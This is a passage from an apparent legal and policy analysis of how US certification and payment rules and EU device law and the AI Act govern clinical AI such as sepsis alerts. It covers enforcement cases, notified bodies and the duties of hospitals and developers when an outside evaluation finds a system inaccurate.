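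But direct review covers certified functions. ONC examines an uncertified one only so far as it interacts with a certified function and matters to that function's performance. If a badly built alert froze the screen on which doctors order drugs, ONC could act, because ordering drugs is a certified function. An alert that appears promptly on the right screen but is usually wrong does not obviously interfere with anything ONC has certified. ONC could argue that decision support is a certified function and that an inaccurate alert defeats its purpose. The developer would reply, correctly, that the text of the criterion has never specified any level of accuracy. Until HTI-5 takes effect, ONC has a better basis for acting, since a developer that disregards a failing result may be neglecting its duty to review risks.

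An evaluator cannot make ONC start a review, even with strong evidence. ONC may refuse to start one, or stop one already under way, at any time and for any reason, for example because another agency is better placed to handle the problem.

If ONC finds a fault, it sends the developer a notice, and the developer normally has 30 days to respond. ONC then requires a corrective plan. ONC also has three stronger measures, each of which affects hospitals differently.

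| Measure | Effect on the developer | Effect on a hospital using the product |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Cannot market, license or sell the product as certified, or certify other products, until ONC lifts the suspension | The product remains certified and still counts for Medicare |
| Termination | Loses the certificate permanently and must tell affected customers | The product no longer counts for Medicare |
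| Ban | Cannot certify new products or update existing certificates | The developer's other certified products still count for Medicare |

ONC does not have to take these measures in order. ONC's *What is Direct Review?* (2022) says that ONC may suspend a certificate at any time if it reasonably believes the product may present a serious risk. Termination is slower because the developer can appeal before it takes effect. The developer has 10 days to give notice of an appeal and 30 days to file it, and a decision normally follows within another 30 days. A ban generally follows termination, or withdrawal of the certificate while a fault is under investigation. To have the ban lifted, the developer must apply in writing and show that it has remedied the problem for affected customers, which may mean giving them another company's certified product.

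It is hard to establish how often ONC has used these powers. ASTP/ONC's guide describes every measure but gives no totals. ONC posts corrective plans, suspensions, withdrawals, terminations and bans on its public product list, but the information is scattered, and a count from that list would be useful research. In April 2013, before direct review existed, the health department announced that a certification body had revoked the certificates of two products from EHRMagic, a small Californian company, after retests showed that they did not meet the requirements.

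ONC says its first aim is to get faults corrected. When direct review was still a proposal, the industry group HIMSS urged ONC to promote continuous improvement rather than concentrate on suspension and termination, Healthcare Dive reported. Restraint also makes practical sense. If ONC terminated a certificate that 500 hospitals like the one in the example relied on, and CMS excused none of them, the hospitals would together lose about $640 million in a year because of a fault in somebody else's product.

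### What a hospital faces after a termination

A hospital that fails to qualify as a meaningful user can apply to CMS for a hardship exception, which would let it keep its full rate for that year. CMS's *CY 2025 Hardship Exception Policy Fact Sheet* (2026) lists the accepted reasons, which include poor internet service, natural disasters, bankruptcy, problems with the software vendor and, as a separate category, decertified technology. The hospital does not have to submit supporting documents with its application, but it should keep them in case of an audit.

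The effect of a termination on a hospital depends on its reporting period. Suppose ONC terminates a product's certificate on 1 September 2027. A hospital whose reporting period ran from January to June can still use the product to submit its data and faces no payment cut. A hospital whose period ran from July to December can apply for an exception in 2028. Without one, the cut would begin in October 2028 if CMS keeps its present calendar, because a hospital's report for one calendar year determines its rates in the fiscal year that starts nine months after that year ends. Even a hospital that did nothing would therefore be paid in full for 13 months after the termination.

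An exception covers one year, and a hospital can have at most five in its lifetime. In principle, the hospital in this example could therefore use the decertified product until the end of 2031 without losing any Medicare money. But CMS decides each application on its merits, and it might well refuse a later one from a hospital that had made no effort to find a replacement.

The software keeps working throughout this period. Termination removes the right to call the product certified but does not affect the hospital's licence to use it. ONC may work with CMS to find remedies for users, but neither agency's rules for these programmes order the hospital to stop using the record system or to switch off a tool inside it. This is sensible for the record system, because suddenly losing medication lists and test results would endanger patients. But staff can turn off a sepsis alert in the settings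 and keep everything else. The certification programme has no measure that targets the alert alone, so its strongest sanction against a bad alert would apply to the record system the hospital needs and leave the alert running.

Hospitals also no longer have to attest each year that they would cooperate with a direct review if ONC asked. CMS removed that attestation, together with a similar one about surveillance, starting with reports for 2026. An earlier CMS filing on omb.report, a site that collects federal paperwork, had still listed the direct-review attestation for that year. Neither attestation required a hospital to act on a review's findings, but the one on direct review was a formal acknowledgment that hospitals had a part in the process.

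### eClinicalWorks and the false certificate

The Department of Justice obtained the largest publicly known penalties connected with certified record software, under fraud and kickback laws. In May 2017, eClinicalWorks, a Massachusetts company that sells record software mainly to doctors' practices, and three of its founders agreed to pay $154.92 million. Three other employees paid a combined $80,000, for a total of $155 million.

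The government alleged that eClinicalWorks had obtained its certificate by deceiving its certification body. One criterion required the software to use a standard set of drug codes. The software passed a test that called for 16 of them, but according to the government, the company had typed those 16 into the program instead of building in the ability to look up any code. The government also alleged that the software did not reliably record orders for scans or check for interactions between drugs, and that the company paid customers to recommend it. The company settled without admitting liability, so no court ruled on these claims.

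The case depended on the link between certification and payment. Doctors who used the software had in good faith claimed federal bonuses for using certified technology, but the product's faults made those claims false. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly causes others to submit false claims for federal money can owe up to three times the government's loss. The Act also rewards people who report fraud. Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had come across the problems while working for New York City, received about $30 million for bringing the original suit.

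Part of the settlement comes close to making an outside judgment binding. In a separate five-year agreement with the health department's inspector general, eClinicalWorks had to hire an independent organisation to assess its quality controls and report on them every six months. It also had to warn customers promptly about safety problems, give them updated software and, if they asked, transfer their data to a competitor, both free of charge. ONC's programme does not routinely require such independent reports. The government obtained them by bargaining with a company that otherwise faced a much larger bill.

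The case also shows that a scripted certification test, which checks a short list of known examples, can miss a product built to pass that list. A standard for sepsis alerts would have the same problem unless it required testing each product on patient records that its developer had never seen.

### Practice Fusion and the paid alerts

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free medical-record software and earned money from advertisers and drug companies. In January 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million, including a criminal fine of about $26 million and about $118.6 million to settle federal and state civil claims. The company admitted taking nearly $1 million from an opioid maker in return for a decision-support alert meant to increase prescriptions of the maker's drugs. Purdue Pharma, which makes OxyContin, later admitted in its own criminal case that it had paid Practice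 Fusion.

The alert prompted doctors to ask patients about pain and then showed a list of treatments that included extended-release opioids. The opioid maker's marketing staff helped design it. It ran from 2016 to 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. According to prosecutors, doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. The civil settlement also covered 13 other sponsored alerts and claims that the software vendor had hidden faults in its software from its certification body.

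Practice Fusion's alert was a set of written rules and had not learned from data, so it was not clinical AI. It is still the clearest American example of harmful decision support inside certified software, and the certificate did nothing to stop it, because the criteria did not cover the soundness of an alert's advice. (One of the facts that HTI-5 removes from certified software is who funded a decision-support tool.)

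Prosecutors could act because a drug company, Purdue, had paid Practice Fusion for the alert, and federal law forbids payments meant to influence prescriptions that federal programmes pay for. The kickback law would not have applied if Practice Fusion had written the same alert carelessly, without money from Purdue. The Epic Sepsis Model resembles that hypothetical case, since nobody has accused Epic of taking payments to shape it or of lying to a certification body.

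The remedy for Practice Fusion went further than the one for eClinicalWorks. Under its agreement with prosecutors, the company needed an independent oversight organisation's approval before it could show doctors any sponsored alert, so the organisation could block an alert by refusing. The arrangement bound one company for a limited time and covered only alerts that somebody had paid for, but it shows that an American authority can make an outside verdict on decision support binding.

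### The chain and the four conditions

Whether certification meets the four conditions for a binding verdict depends on what the verdict is about.

| Condition | The software fails a certification criterion | A sepsis alert is not accurate enough |
|---|---|---|
| The law recognises the evaluator | Yes: the laboratory, the certification body or ONC | No; an outside evaluator can only complain |
| The standard is fixed | Yes: the criterion and its test method | No |
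| A named party has a duty | Yes: the developer must correct the fault | No, once HTI-5 ends the developer's duty to review risks |
| A consequence follows | Yes: suspension, loss of the certificate or a ban | No |

The middle column shows a real system of enforcement that binds the developer. The hospital is affected only at the end, through a loss of income that comes late and that CMS can waive. Even if ONC added an accuracy standard for sepsis alerts, the developer would have to meet it, and a hospital that left a failing alert on would not have broken any rule.

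CMS could influence hospitals more directly through the reports that determine their payment. Since 2024, hospitals have had to attest that they assessed the safety of their record systems against the SAFER Guides, a set of federal checklists. CMS could also require them to attest that they run no predictive tool with a current failing verdict. A hospital that could not do so would lose the same 2.4 points, but it could avoid the loss by switching off the alert, at almost no cost. CMS could make this change in its annual revision of the measures, but it would first need a recognised evaluator and a standard, neither of which exists yet.

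## How the EU assesses a medical AI system before it is sold

In the European Union, a developer needs a certificate from an outside assessor before it can sell most clinical AI to hospitals. Medical device law already requires this. Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, allows a device to go on the market or into service only if it complies with the regulation. The AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for high-risk AI, which the same assessor will check. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, delayed these requirements for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028.

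The assessor is called a notified body. It is an independent organisation, usually a private company, that an EU state has designated to check products against EU law. The developer chooses its notified body and pays the fees.

### Whether a sepsis alert needs an outside assessor

Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, and the regulation lists predicting disease as one such purpose. Fimea, the Finnish medicines regulator, advises that deciding whether software is a device almost always takes a case-by-case assessment by the manufacturer. A sepsis alert clearly qualifies as a device because it uses an individual patient's data to calculate their risk of a disease and prompts a clinician to act. The record system around it mostly stores and displays information, which is not a medical purpose. So the EU procedure, unlike American certification, examines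 the alert itself.

Devices fall into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in rising order of risk. Rule 11 of the regulation puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa at least. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Read literally, this puts a sepsis alert in class III, since untreated sepsis can kill. Under the official guidance on software, the class can be lower, because it also depends on how much the clinician relies on the output. For a critically ill patient, software is in class III if it makes the diagnosis, IIb if it drives the next step in care, and IIa if it only informs the clinician. A developer can therefore influence the class by how it describes the alert's purpose.

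It cannot avoid a notified body that way, because all three classes need one. The alert is therefore also high-risk under the AI Act. Article 6(1) makes a medical AI system high-risk if it is a device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules require a notified body to assess it. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), joint guidance from the national device authorities and the EU's AI Board, confirms that AI devices in classes IIa, IIb and III are high-risk. High-risk status under the AI Act does not change a device's class. The Omnibus narrowed the term "safety component" to leave out features that only save time or help the user, but this does not affect an alert that is itself a device.

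### What the device rules already require

A developer selling a sepsis alert in the EU today must run a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. It must also compile a technical file and a clinical evaluation. The notified body audits the quality system and reviews the documentation before issuing a certificate. It then audits the developer at least once a year and must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

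The notified body may read the files for only a sample of a developer's products before certification. In class IIa it must examine the file for at least one device from each category, and in class IIb for at least one from each narrower group of similar devices. The Medical Device Coordination Group confirms that this sampling will continue for high-risk AI. A developer with several class IIa prediction tools in one category could therefore receive a certificate covering its sepsis alert after the notified body had read only the file for its falls model. The notified body would examine other files later, while the certificate was in force.

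Some older software has not gone through even this assessment. Under the directive that preceded the regulation, developers could classify much clinical software as class I and declare it compliant themselves. They may keep selling many of those products until the end of 2028 if they declared compliance before the regulation took effect in May 2021, applied to a notified body in time and have not significantly changed the product.

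The regulation requires a device to achieve the performance its manufacturer intended, but sets no minimum AUROC for a sepsis alert. The developer's own claim therefore becomes a standard the product has to meet. If the developer had sold the first Epic Sepsis Model in the EU with a claimed AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, Michigan's result of 0.63 would have been evidence that the device did not comply. The developer could still have disputed Michigan's definition of sepsis, but that dispute would have been about whether the device complied with the law.

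A weakness of this standard is that a developer can make it easier to meet by claiming less. The notified body must still judge whether the clinical benefit outweighs the risk, and a very modest claim would make that harder to show.

### What Article 43 adds

Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the developer of a medical AI system must follow the device procedure, and from August 2028 the notified body will check the Act's requirements as part of that assessment. These requirements cover risk management, training and test data, documentation, automatic logs, instructions for the deployer, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The developer can keep one technical file and one quality system for both the AI Act and device law.

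The most relevant requirement for an outside verdict is in Article 9. The developer must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose. The developer of a sepsis alert will therefore have to set a pass mark before the test, which HTI-1 never required. But the developer chooses both the measure and the threshold. It could decide that an AUROC of 0.60 is enough, and the notified body would have to judge whether that suited the alert's purpose. Two developers with different notified bodies could therefore have different pass marks for the same task. The developer must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions, so hospitals will see the result even if they never see the reasoning behind the threshold.

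The AI Act defines testing data as data used for "an independent evaluation" of the system before it goes on sale, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The developer can run that evaluation itself, just as it could run the "external" tests in HTI-1.

Annex VII of the Act gives the notified body stronger powers to check the developer's work. The body gets full access to the training, validation and test data where relevant, and it can demand more evidence or tests. If the developer's tests do not satisfy the body, it must carry out adequate tests itself. If all other reasonable means have failed, it can ask for access to the trained model and its parameters. If the problem is the training data, the developer must retrain the system before applying again. The Omnibus also brought the assessment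 of the AI quality system and the later audits into the device procedure.

These powers would let a notified body repeat the Michigan study before a system is sold. It could obtain records from a hospital the developer had never worked with, run the model on them and compare its accuracy with the developer's claim. But the Act does not require this when the developer's own tests look adequate in the documentation, and getting access to tens of thousands of patient records is slow and expensive.

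Models that hospitals retrain after the sale, such as the second Epic model, present another difficulty. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but a change that the developer planned and the notified body reviewed at the start does not count as one. A developer could therefore describe the local retraining in its file and obtain one certificate for all its customers. The notified body would then have assessed the retraining method, but the model running in a particular hospital might have been tested only by that hospital or the developer.

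### Refusing, restricting and withdrawing a certificate

A notified body that is not satisfied can refuse the certificate, but it must give reasons. Without the certificate, the developer cannot lawfully sell the product. The developer may apply to another notified body, but not to two at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose any earlier refusal.

The notified body can also issue a certificate that restricts the device to certain groups of patients or requires the developer to do a follow-up study. Such limits could suit sepsis alerts well. For example, a certificate for the second Epic model could exclude patients who develop sepsis in their first hour, before they have a blood count.

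Certificates last five years at most. If the notified body finds that a product no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the developer corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets. Both the device regulation and the AI Act impose this duty, and the developer can appeal.

A developer that loses its certificate loses the right to sell the product. This sanction is much more direct than a delayed cut in a hospital's Medicare income, and it falls on the company that can fix the model. Losing the certificate does not by itself switch off an alert that a hospital has already installed. Whether the alert is switched off depends on the developer's corrective action, the deployer's duties and the powers of national authorities.

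### Clinical AI that no outsider assesses

Whether an outsider examines a clinical AI system depends on its device class, who built it and what the developer says it is for.

| System | Who assesses it before use | High-risk under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert sold to hospitals | Notified body | Yes, from 2 August 2028 |
| Ordinary class I software | Developer | No |
| Sepsis alert that a hospital builds for its own patients | The hospital | No |
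| Emergency triage tool that is not a medical device | Developer | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |

Rule 11 puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in a higher class, so little clinical AI should remain in class I. According to Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines of June 2026 prevent developers from using self-certification to keep class I software out of the high-risk category. That reading is hard to reconcile with Article 6(1), which applies only if the device needs third-party assessment, or with the Medical Device Coordination Group's table, which lists ordinary class I devices as not high-risk. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, thinks some class I devices may fall outside the high-risk category.

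Hospital-built tools are a larger gap. Article 5(5) of the device regulation lets a hospital make a device for its own use without a notified body. The hospital must still meet the general safety and performance requirements, document the device, review how it performs and not pass it to another organisation. It must also show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs at the right level of performance. Because no notified body is involved, the AI Act does not treat such a tool as high-risk under Article 6(1). The Medical Device Coordination Group acknowledges that hospital-built AI carries inherent risks and has promised further guidance.

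If an independent evaluator found that every commercial sepsis alert performed badly, that would help a hospital justify building its own under the exemption. The hospital would find it harder to keep relying on the exemption if an evaluator later passed a commercial product. The hospital's own tool could be worse than any of these commercial products, and no outsider would have tested it.

Annex III of the AI Act, a separate list of high-risk uses, includes emergency triage. According to Osborne Clarke, the draft guidelines cover a system that ranks patients in an emergency department even if it makes no clinical assessment. They exclude tools that only manage appointments, identify patients or transcribe emergency calls. If the triage tool is not a medical device, the developer checks its own quality system and technical file without a notified body. If the tool also gives clinical guidance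 about individual patients, it probably is a device. The Omnibus settled that a system that is both a medical device and on the Annex III list follows the device procedure.

A developer may assess its own tool without an outside assessor if the tool only sets the order in which patients are seen, even though such a tool can do as much harm as one that also suggests a diagnosis. This gives a developer that wants to avoid outside assessment a reason to describe its product as managing the queue.

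A hospital that builds its own triage tool would probably still have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements and assess its own compliance. The Act treats an organisation that develops a system and puts it into service for its own use as the developer, and Annex III applies whether or not a notified body is involved.

### Where an independent verdict could enter

An evaluator's findings can already enter the procedure as clinical evidence. The device regulation requires a clinical evaluation to consider both favourable and unfavourable data, and published studies count as clinical data. A developer that sold the first Epic model in Europe would have had to address the Michigan paper in its file, and a notified body could have asked why the paper did not change the developer's conclusions. This requirement is stronger than HTI-1, which did not require developers to search for outside studies.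 Still, the developer writes the evaluation and could give more weight to a favourable study such as Prisma Health's. The evaluator has no right to appear before the notified body or to see how the developer answered.

An evaluator's verdict would carry more weight if it came from a test that EU law recognised. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* describes the usual method, in which legislation states essential requirements in general terms and European standards organisations write the technical detail in harmonised standards. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a product meeting the standard also meets the requirements it covers. A harmonised standard could set the test and the pass mark for sepsis alerts, and a notified body would find it difficult to set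 aside an evaluator's result under that standard. The standard would remain voluntary, so a developer could try to prove compliance some other way.

The Commission can go further by adopting common specifications, which developers must follow unless they can justify an equivalent solution. Its 2022 specifications set numerical thresholds for some laboratory tests. A first-line HIV antibody test, for example, must have a specificity of at least 99.5%, meaning that no more than 5 in 1,000 uninfected blood donors may test positive. The sepsis model in the Michigan study had a specificity of 83%, but the two figures are not comparable as measures of quality, because laboratories can confirm HIV infection, while experts disagree about when sepsis begins. The HIV example shows that EU device law can contain a pass mark. El Filali and Bedar object to fixed thresholds, but the Commission has set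 them where the measurement is stable.

An evaluator could also become a notified body. Its verdict would then have full legal force, since it could refuse the certificate. The Omnibus added a list of codes that define what each body may assess. For a sepsis alert, the evaluator would need the code for AI in medical devices and probably the one for machine learning on structured data, such as vital signs and laboratory results. It would also need designation under the device regulation, but the Omnibus lets it apply once under both laws where the device rules permit this.

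The evaluator would give up some freedom in exchange. A notified body may not design, sell or use high-risk AI systems, and it may not advise the companies it assesses. The Michigan team could not have qualified while it belonged to a health system that used such tools. A notified body also assesses only the developers that hire it, so it could not decide on its own to test a widely used product that seemed to put patients at risk. An evaluator that wanted to keep that freedom might run tests as a subcontractor and leave the decision to a notified body, but the AI Act allows this only with the developer's agreement.

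### Standards, assessors and the new dates

When the EU postponed the high-risk rules, the European Parliament and Council cited late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Niestadt, 2026), lists the same problems and adds that member states had been slow to designate the bodies that carry out assessments. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, is writing AI standards, including one on data and bias. These standards cover many kinds of AI, so even if they were finished, somebody would still have to decide how many sepsis cases an alert must catch.

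The Commission first proposed to tie the start of the rules to the readiness of the standards, with 2 August 2028 as the latest date for medical devices. The final law fixes that date, which makes it easier for companies to plan, but the rules will start even if the standards don't exist yet. The Commission estimated that changing the timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

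Parliament voted for the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council approved it on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The main dates for medical AI are now these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | The Commission's guidelines on combining the AI Act with product rules are due |
| 2 August 2027 | The Commission's decisions on which overlapping duties to limit are due |
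| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for Annex III uses such as emergency triage |
| 27 January 2028 | Deadline for existing device assessors to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older systems intended for public authorities must comply |

The January 2028 deadline is meant to prevent a shortage of assessors. Until they obtain the new designation, notified bodies for medical devices may assess AI requirements if their independence and competence in AI were tested for their existing designation. The law's introductory text describes this power as lasting 18 months, which would end it six months before the device duties begin. Article 43 sets 18 months only as the deadline for applying for the new designation, so a notified body that has applied could presumably continue while its application is pending.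 If the power instead ended after 18 months, developers could face a shortage of qualified assessors just when they needed them.

A product already on sale may avoid the new requirements for much longer. The high-risk rules will apply to a system first sold before 2 August 2028 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The Medical Device Coordination Group had interpreted the original Act more strictly, applying the deadline to each unit, so any copy delivered later would have had to comply. The Omnibus applies the deadline to the type and model instead. A developer that sells one copy of a sepsis alert in July 2028 can keep selling the same design for years without an AI Act assessment, although the device rules still apply. Old designs can stay in use for years, as the first Epic model did. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, which may bring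 in many products sold to public hospitals.

### The attempt to take medical devices out

Annex I of the AI Act divides product laws into two lists. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, which includes medical devices. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, such as aircraft, and the EU instead writes corresponding requirements into the law for that sector. During the negotiations, Parliament proposed moving medical devices to Section B. According to Taylor Wessing, the trade associations MedTech Europe and BVMed had campaigned for a single procedure under the device rules. The final compromise moved machinery to Section B and left medical devices in Section A.

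The industry correctly argues that two laws now require risk management, quality systems and technical files for the same product. Combining the paperwork removes only part of the cost. The opposing argument is that the device rules do not explicitly address risks specific to AI, as the Medical Device Coordination Group points out. According to Niestadt, the Standing Committee of European Doctors warned that revising the device law could make the AI Act's safeguards inapplicable.

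That revision is a separate proposal, COM(2025) 1023, which the Commission published in December 2025. It would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. It was still a draft in June 2026, and the Omnibus did not adopt it. If it passes before August 2028, the high-risk requirements described here may never apply in their present form to a sepsis alert. The draft could also change how the EU classifies medical software, and therefore how many products need a notified body.

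The Omnibus contains a smaller version of the same idea. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where device law already gives equal or better protection, and it may limit the matching duties in the AI Act. Those duties include the Article 9 thresholds and the Article 15 rules on accuracy, the parts most useful to an independent evaluator. The Commission cannot use this power to limit Article 43 or the notified body's testing powers in Annex VII. A notified body could therefore still have the right to run its own tests, but the Act might no longer explicitly require a threshold to test against.

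### The PIP breast implants

The best-known failure of this kind of assessment involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. From about 2000, PIP filled some of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of medical silicone. It kept the purchases out of its business records and falsified invoices. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen report that TÜV Rheinland, PIP's German notified body, carried out eight conformity assessments at the factory between 1998 and 2008 and approved PIP each time. TÜV announced every visit in advance, never physically examined an implant and never audited the business records. The French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

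Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. Two German courts rejected her claim, and Germany's highest civil court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the device directive in force at the time required of notified bodies. The court's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that they had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations, including deciding whether the certificate could stand. The court also held that the purpose of notified bodies' involvement in the procedure is to protect patients. It left their liability to national law, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent.

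The current regulation fixes part of the problem by requiring unannounced audits. Software is also easier to check than silicone in one respect, since every copy of a version is the same and an assessor can run it on new data. But PIP's fraud succeeded because its assessor relied on records the company had prepared, and a notified body that reads a developer's test report without running the model is in a similar position. Even without fraud, the report can mislead the notified body if the developer tested the model on patients chosen for convenience.

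One scandal cannot show how reliable notified bodies are in general, and the figures that would help are scarce. Notified bodies have to record refusals, suspensions and withdrawals in Eudamed, the EU's device database, but its certificate section became compulsory only in May 2026. Even complete figures would be hard to interpret, because a developer that expects a refusal can withdraw its application first, and assessors often ask for corrections until a file passes. A low refusal rate could therefore mean that assessors are lenient or that they make developers fix their products. A better test would be to run a sample of certified sepsis alerts on the records of hospitals that had no part in their development, and count how many reach the accuracy stated in their instructions.

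The most useful part of the Schmitt ruling for an outside evaluator is the notified body's duty to respond to evidence. The Court of Justice of the European Union was interpreting the old directive, but the current regulation also obliges notified bodies to act when a product stops meeting the requirements. An evaluator who finds that a product performs well below the developer's claim can send the result to the notified body named on the label. The notified body does not have to accept the finding, but ignoring it would be a legal risk because a patient harmed by the alert could later use the evaluator's letter in court.

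## What EU law requires when a system in use is found unsafe

A notified body certifies a product on the evidence it has at the time, and evidence against the product may arrive later. Suppose a developer first sells a sepsis alert in the EU in September 2028, just after the AI Act's high-risk duties begin for medical devices, and claims an AUROC of at least 0.76. In 2029 a university group tests that claim and finds, as the Michigan study did, that the alert has an AUROC of 0.63 and misses two-thirds of sepsis cases. The group sends its failing verdict to a hospital that uses the alert, to the developer and to the national authority for medical devices. EU law gives each different duties.

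### The hospital

Article 26 of the AI Act binds the deployer, in this case the hospital (European Commission, *Article 26*). The hospital must follow the developer's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system, keep the automatic logs for at least six months and cooperate with the authorities.

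The monitoring duty is limited because the hospital monitors "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the developer writes. If the instructions require staff only to check that alerts arrive on time, the hospital doesn't have to count the sepsis cases that the alert misses. Six months of logs is also a shorter record than the 11 months of hospital stays covered by the Michigan study.

Article 26(5) applies when a hospital has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The hospital must then, without undue delay, inform the developer or distributor, inform the authority and stop using the system. It doesn't have to wait for an order. Article 26 sets no conditions for switching the system back on.

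If staff identify a serious incident, the hospital must immediately report it, first to the developer and then to the importer or distributor and the authority. This duty works better for sudden failures than for poor accuracy. An alert set to catch 60% of sepsis cases misses 40% even when it works as designed, and staff may never connect a patient's death with an alert that did not appear. Poor accuracy can be detected only by counting results over thousands of stays, which evaluators do but hospitals rarely do.

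### When a hospital has "reason to consider" a system risky

A hospital's duty under Article 26 depends on the facts it has, and probably not on what it believes. The matching duty for developers, in Article 20, applies when they "consider or have reason to consider" that a system breaks the rules, so it covers both actual belief and good grounds for belief. Article 26 mentions only the grounds. A hospital that read a sound report and was not persuaded could therefore break the law by leaving the alert on. It is less clear whether a report gives a hospital such grounds if nobody there has read it. A paper in a journal might not be enough, but it would be hard for the hospital to argue that a letter to its medical director was not.

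The grounds must concern a "risk", and most disputes would arise over this requirement. The AI Act takes its definition from the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, under which a product presents a risk if it could harm people more than is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose and normal use. An inaccurate alert does not necessarily meet that definition.

With results like Michigan's, a hospital could argue that the alert might speed up treatment for a few patients, that the patients it missed were no worse off than they would be without it, and that switching it off would do more harm than good. The evaluator would reply that nurses who trust an alert watch unflagged patients less closely, and that thousands of false alarms take staff time away from other patients. Either side could be right, and the AUROC doesn't show which. An evaluator who wants a report to trigger the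 duty should also measure the alert's effect on care, for example whether unflagged patients with sepsis wait longer for treatment once a ward starts using it.

The risk must also come from use "in accordance with the instructions". If the evaluator chose a cut-off that the instructions rule out, the hospital can answer that the result doesn't apply to it. Epic's complaint about Michigan's cut-off would be stronger as a legal argument here than it was as a scientific one.

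A hospital could also fairly object that the test took place elsewhere, on different patients, but this objection has limited force. The first Epic model fell short of Epic's own figures at every hospital in the pooled studies, so no hospital could safely assume it was the exception. Article 26 requires only that use "may" result in a risk, and "without undue delay" presumably leaves time for a quick check of local records but not for a year-long study.

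A careful report that follows the instructions, explains how patients could come to harm and reaches the hospital directly would probably give the hospital a reason to suspend use. This is an interpretation of the text, and courts have not tested it because the duty has not started. The Commission could easily make the point clearer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus that amended the AI Act in July, added Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines. Those guidelines could state that a failing verdict from a suitably independent body is a reason to suspend use unless the hospital has better evidence about its own patients. Guidelines don't bind courts, but a hospital's lawyers would take them seriously.

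### Who may stop a running system

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examines 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI, asking what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping and whose knowledge counts. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything. Only three, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop a system already running.

In the EU, private parties hold the power to halt an AI system in use. The deployer suspends the system under Article 26, and the person overseeing it can interrupt it under Article 14, which requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar. According to Perez, no public authority may use either power. Vietnam's law, by contrast, lets state agencies require a temporary suspension after a serious incident.

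Staff can easily turn off a sepsis alert in its settings, but the AI Act doesn't specify who in the hospital makes that decision or what evidence is enough. It also gives no particular weight to what an outside evaluator knows.

Perez somewhat overstates how little an authority can do. As a footnote in the article explains, the AI Act defines a recall to include taking a system out of service or disabling its use, so a recall order can apply to an alert that is already installed. The authority has to complete an evaluation first, so it can't have the alert disabled immediately.

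Perez also had two language models from different companies classify some 1,400 reported AI incidents. In about 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. When the harm came from information, such as a biased risk score, somebody usually had the practical means to intervene, but nobody had clear authority. A database of reported incidents is a poor sample of hospital software, and the first Epic model doesn't quite fit the pattern, because hospitals had the means and the authority to turn it off but no duty to do so.

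### The developer

Most of the developer's duties already apply under the Medical Device Regulation. A developer that has reason to believe its device does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall aims to get back devices that users already have. Software cannot be sent back, so in practice a recall means disabling or replacing the installed version. If the device poses a serious risk, the developer must also inform the authorities and the notified body.

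An outside verdict can trigger these duties in two ways. First, the developer must keep monitoring its product after the sale, and its monitoring plan must cover specialist literature and user complaints, so it can't ignore a published test. Second, a result well below the developer's own claim is evidence that the device does not comply.

The developer can choose how to correct the problem. It could retrain the model, or leave it unchanged and lower the claim to 0.60. Lowering the claim would make the documents match the product but would not help patients. The developer could still call it corrective action unless the notified body objected.

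Developers must also report serious incidents, meaning those that led or might lead to death or a serious decline in health. They have 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 days if a patient has died or unexpectedly become much worse, and two days if there is a serious threat to public health. The regulation's definition of an incident includes inadequate information from the manufacturer. An evaluator could argue that an overstated accuracy figure is inadequate information and that it might lead to a death.

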